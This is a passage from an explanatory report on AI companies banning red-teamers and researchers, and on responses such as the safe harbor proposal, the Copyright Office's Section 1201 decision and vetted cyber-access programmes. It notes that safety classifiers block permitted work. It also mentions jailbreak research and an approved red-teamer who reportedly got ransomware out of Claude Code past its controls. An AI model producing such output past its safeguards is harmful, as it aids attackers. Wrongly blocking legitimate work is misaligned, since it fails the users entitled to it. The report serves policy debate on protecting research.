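Providers sometimes restore accounts without an appeal. On June 5, 2026, a fault caused OpenAI to suspend some users by mistake. OpenAI restored their access and emailed them within about three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). The user whose two appeals failed received a ban email the same day. OpenAI may have had a separate reason for that ban, or its correction may have missed the account. The user could not find out because the staff member refused to discuss the decision.

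### What a reversal does not give back

Financial losses are the easiest to measure. The subscriber banned on June 25 regained access but not the paid plan. log4j lost the $500 in credit and saved resets, which renew a user's allowance. 新智元 described log4j's account as fully restored, but in the parts of the email it quoted, OpenAI promised only access and uninterrupted use. It is unclear whether the credit and resets were restored.

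Companies may also handle payments separately from appeals. During a temporary suspension, OpenAI directs refund questions to its support address and appeals to the link in the notice. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developers' blog, argues that access, appeals and billing can also be out of sync at Anthropic. Anthropic gave chasepd only a partial refund. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a UK developer appealing to OpenAI listed a $200 ChatGPT plan, bought on March 4, 2026, among their urgent concerns. In its guidelines, Midjourney threatens a ban "without refund" for breaking the rules with its image editor, according to ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines*.

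For a researcher, the conversations may matter more than the money, because they record what the model did. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can download depending on the violation. That could be a serious problem for a red-teamer, since the flagged conversations are the test results and also what Anthropic has most reason to withhold. OpenAI staff directed the user banned on June 5 to a privacy portal for a copy of several years' work.

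A reversal can't restore lost time. If the Canadian researchers had won an appeal a month after their deadline, the ten dropped questions would still have been missing from their published results.

The violation may also stay on the account's record. At least in 2024, OpenAI's automated system counted past violations when deciding whether to send a warning or cut off access, and it is unclear whether a successful appeal clears them. A tester who doesn't know whether a violation still counts has good reason to avoid risky experiments.

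### Courts and regulators

None of the testers in these cases is known to have sued a provider over a ban or complained to a regulator. Boucher came closest, with his request under Canadian privacy law. A dispute could have gone unnoticed in private arbitration, though the small sums involved make that unlikely.

The Digital Services Act also lets European users challenge certain moderation decisions through a company's internal complaints system, and it provides for independent bodies that settle disputes out of court. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints about accounts suspended in the previous six months. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so someone banned from ChatGPT or Claude could not use it.

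It is also unclear how much of a tester's work the law covers. Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude's website to be covered. A researcher who loses API access during an experiment may therefore have fewer rights than a TikTok user whose video is removed.

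## What providers and others changed in response

No court or regulator is known to have reversed any of these suspensions, so attempts to protect testers have depended mostly on AI companies changing their own rules. Since 2024, researchers have proposed promises for companies to make and have asked for an exemption from US copyright law. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, has published a standard legal statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun vetting security professionals. Each measure can be judged by whether it would have kept someone's account open or restored it sooner.

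### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues published their safe harbor proposal on March 5, 2024, with an open letter to AI companies. Hundreds of people had signed the letter at its launch, and more than 350 had two weeks later. In computer security, a safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against hackers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The proposal would extend that promise to research on any behaviour a usage policy forbids, and add a second promise about accounts.

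Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue a researcher who acted in good faith. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and would waive any terms of service that forbade it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state that the researcher had acted in good faith.

The technical safe harbor covers suspensions. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, including research that hurt its interests, and would reinstate accounts it had penalised by mistake. This promise is much more relevant to the documented cases than protection from lawsuits, since no provider is known to have sued any of these testers.

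In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had listed, avoid harming users, and stop if they came across private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The paper suggests that universities, non-profits or government bodies could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's API keys. A company could then trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to give up this much control could instead commit to an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. The company would publish its criteria, respond within a set time and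 explain its decisions.

Advance vetting would have suited the doctoral student whose work OpenAI flagged as "cyber abuse", the laboratory that lost its API access, and the Canadian government team that received a warning over a public benchmark. All belonged to institutions that could have vouched for them. But vetting could exclude the harshest critics, because a company might accept only a few friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, should help choose the partners.

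The proposal fits the best-known cases less well. Southen co-wrote it but posted his film frames within hours of making them, and Pliny publishes jailbreaks on X without waiting 90 days. A company could reasonably say that neither had followed the disclosure rules. Southen and Boucher could reply that Midjourney had given them no rules, and Boucher had found only a billing address to write to.

Other cases fall outside the proposal. It covers only released models, so it would not have helped Labenz, who was testing GPT-4 before its release. It also covers only research into an AI system's own behaviour, but rfrisch and log4j were using OpenAI's models to examine other things.

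### Whether attackers could claim the same protection

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. They reply that protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, and not on who they said they were. An attacker who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. They take this argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media platforms.

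This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court can wait for the evidence, but it is less convincing for suspensions. A company that sees what looks like an attack has to act while the account is still in use, usually before the user has reported or published anything it could judge. Waiting gives a real attacker more time, but suspending the account first may cause an honest researcher to miss a deadline, even if the appeal succeeds.

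The paper partly concedes this by accepting that a company may need to review an exemption in advance, or at least when it suspends someone unfairly. A company could still suspend suspicious accounts immediately if it reviewed researchers' appeals within a day or two. An attacker who lied would then gain only a quick review, and a researcher would lose a few days instead of the two months chasepd spent waiting for Anthropic.

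In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI explains that it vets security professionals by asking applicants for extra identification and information about their work. It does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but it considers them useful in combination with its other safeguards. The same reasoning could support a programme for people who test the models themselves.

### What the providers promised

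Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but said that some ambiguity remained about which activities it protected.

The word "academic" is probably one problem. It clearly describes a doctoral student, but it may not cover Figueroa, who was working for Mozilla when OpenAI warned him about his attempts to jailbreak o1, and it would be hard to apply to Pliny. It is also unclear how much the extension helps people whose accounts are at risk, because safe harbors of this kind traditionally protect people from legal action. The promise evidently did not prevent OpenAI from deactivating the account of a student doing academic research on model behaviour in 2026, though the wording may have changed by then and an automated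 system may have made the decision.

Other companies offered less in early 2024. According to a summary of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Google offered legal protections for conventional security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta did too, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Midjourney offered no safe harbor.

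Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the proposal, then took it to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they accused AI companies of discouraging safety research by "implicitly threatening to ban" people who exposed flaws. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. OpenAI's extension therefore fell short of what the proposal had asked for.

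The general rules at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney still give the companies wide discretion, and none requires them to keep a researcher's account open. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is hard to reconcile with its 2024 extension unless academic research counts as an exception.

A safe harbor would also leave some of the pressure on researchers in place, because a company that promises to restore their accounts can hardly promise to hire them too. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that some researchers feared hurting their chances of a job at the companies they tested.

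### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI models. Supporters asked the office to widen it to research on other harmful output, including copyright infringement.

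The supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, and a group of academics, among them Longpre and Klyman. They argued that fear of suspension and legal trouble was already limiting research. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024) cites *Masterkey*, a study of automated jailbreaks whose researchers said they had "only conducted a small experiment" because of usage limits and the risk of suspension. This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, since the researchers reported it in their own paper and nobody had yet banned them.

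They also cited Southen's bans without naming him. Like many others, they mistakenly presented the "come find You" clause as Midjourney's response to him, although the clause predates the bans.

The request had strong support within the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner backed legal protection for research on harmful AI output. The Commerce Department agency that advises on these decisions also favoured an exemption, although it thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of the research. Opponents included software companies, the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and groups representing creators. They argued that the exemption was too broad and that the researchers' real problem was the terms of service.

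On October 18, 2024, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research "socially important" and finds that it would probably qualify as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. But Perlmutter concluded that Section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers. The Librarian accepted her recommendation that month.

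Perlmutter disagreed with the academics' argument that an account suspension was a technical barrier, and that a researcher who opened a new account with another credit card and phone number might be illegally circumventing it. She reasoned that breaking into a login system could violate Section 1201, but most district courts had held that logging in with valid credentials did not, even if the user had no permission. By that reasoning, a banned researcher such as Southen who opened another account might be breaking a contract, but would not need this exemption.

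She took a similar view of rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. One supposed way around them was to wait longer after each error, a method OpenAI taught developers in its own documentation.

An exemption could not have stopped a provider from closing an account. Section 1201 determines whether someone has broken a federal law, but a provider closes an account under its own contract, using its own servers. The researchers had acknowledged that the exemption "would not change terms of service". Perlmutter quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection does "not prevent account suspensions". The exemption would have removed one legal risk for Southen, but Midjourney could still have banned him.

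The proposed text was also weak because it covered only research on a computer that the researcher had lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the owner's or operator's authorisation. ChatGPT and Midjourney run on their providers' servers, so researchers would have needed the provider's permission, and with that permission they would not have needed an exemption.

The decision did give researchers some reassurance. The Copyright Office believes that ordinary testing through a valid account probably does not violate Section 1201, though it stressed that it was not approving breaches of contract. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might act, and supporters can apply again in the next three-year round.

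### HackerOne's standard statement

HackerOne, which had supported the exemption, later tried to get companies to protect researchers directly. On January 20, 2026, it announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement for companies that want outsiders to test their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the statement authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over it. HackerOne offers it alongside an older statement for conventional security research.

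Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new statement built on the older one and on the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. The new statement also covers AI safety research and unintended model behaviour, which conventional security rules often leave out.

With a shared statement, researchers would not have to interpret a different promise at each company. It could also help with rules such as Anthropic's, which forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization", since a company that adopted the statement would have given at least some authorisation in advance. But the statement is mainly a promise about legal action, and a company could presumably honour it while its automated systems kept suspending testers. None of the providers in these cases is known to have adopted it.

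### Vetted access for security work

Of these measures, the vetting programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most difference to users. They relax some safeguards for approved people, which can prevent a false positive instead of correcting it later.

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, companies could apply for whole teams as well as individuals. OpenAI expected its classifiers to improve and hoped that very few users would then need to join. It also had an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed even more capable or permissive models.

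By the time of GPT-5.5, the programme was more elaborate. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels: ordinary access, access with "more precise safeguards" for verified defensive work, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most defenders were supposed to need only the middle level, which covered tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Penetration testers who had to prove that an attack would work could apply for the specialised model, which came with stronger identity checks and closer account control. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red.

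Approved members still faced some safeguards and were not guaranteed access to every model. They could test only systems they owned or had permission to test, and they could not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI also continued to prohibit creating malware and stealing data. A member whose legitimate request was blocked could send support the exact message, the time and the request's ID, which is an improvement on appealing a "cyber abuse" notice that doesn't identify the request.

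OpenAI did not promise in its description of the programme to keep approved members' accounts open. At least two users who said they had approval lost their accounts in the June 2026 deactivations, so vetting did not reliably protect even the people it was designed for.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until Anthropic introduced three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access) with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use the API or Claude Enterprise can apply for any tier, but users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans qualify only for Defense Access. This could be a problem for freelance penetration testers with ordinary subscriptions, whose job often includes proving that an attack works.

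People who run into blocks can use Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form to request an adjustment to the safeguards. This is probably the form that chasepd saw Anthropic launch for security professionals, but it may have come too late for chasepd because it isn't for restoring banned accounts. Vetting can be much faster than an appeal: according to an earlier version of the instructions, Anthropic aimed to decide applications within two business days.

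Approved users still encounter blocks. In a message dated September 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block ransomware development regardless of a customer's status. Customers who thought Anthropic had blocked permitted work by mistake could use a separate form to have staff review that block. But in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the approved red-teamer who had still got ransomware out of Claude Code called the controls "more of a suggestion" than a hard limit. Like its classifiers, Anthropic's vetting could therefore still obstruct permitted work and let forbidden work through.

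If these programmes had existed in their current form and worked as intended, they would probably have helped chasepd, rfrisch and log4j, who were experienced in security and knew their work might look suspicious. They would have been less useful to the recruiter who pasted in résumés or the developer who built an export tool, because neither had any reason to think they needed approval.

These programmes also do little for people who test the models themselves. OpenAI's programme covers systems that members own or have permission to test, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT unless OpenAI agrees. Anthropic likewise describes its programme as help for verified security professionals with tasks such as authorised penetration tests. The Canadian researchers were counting how often GPT-4o-mini answered harmful requests, and permission to look for network vulnerabilities would not have covered their questions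 about political persuasion.
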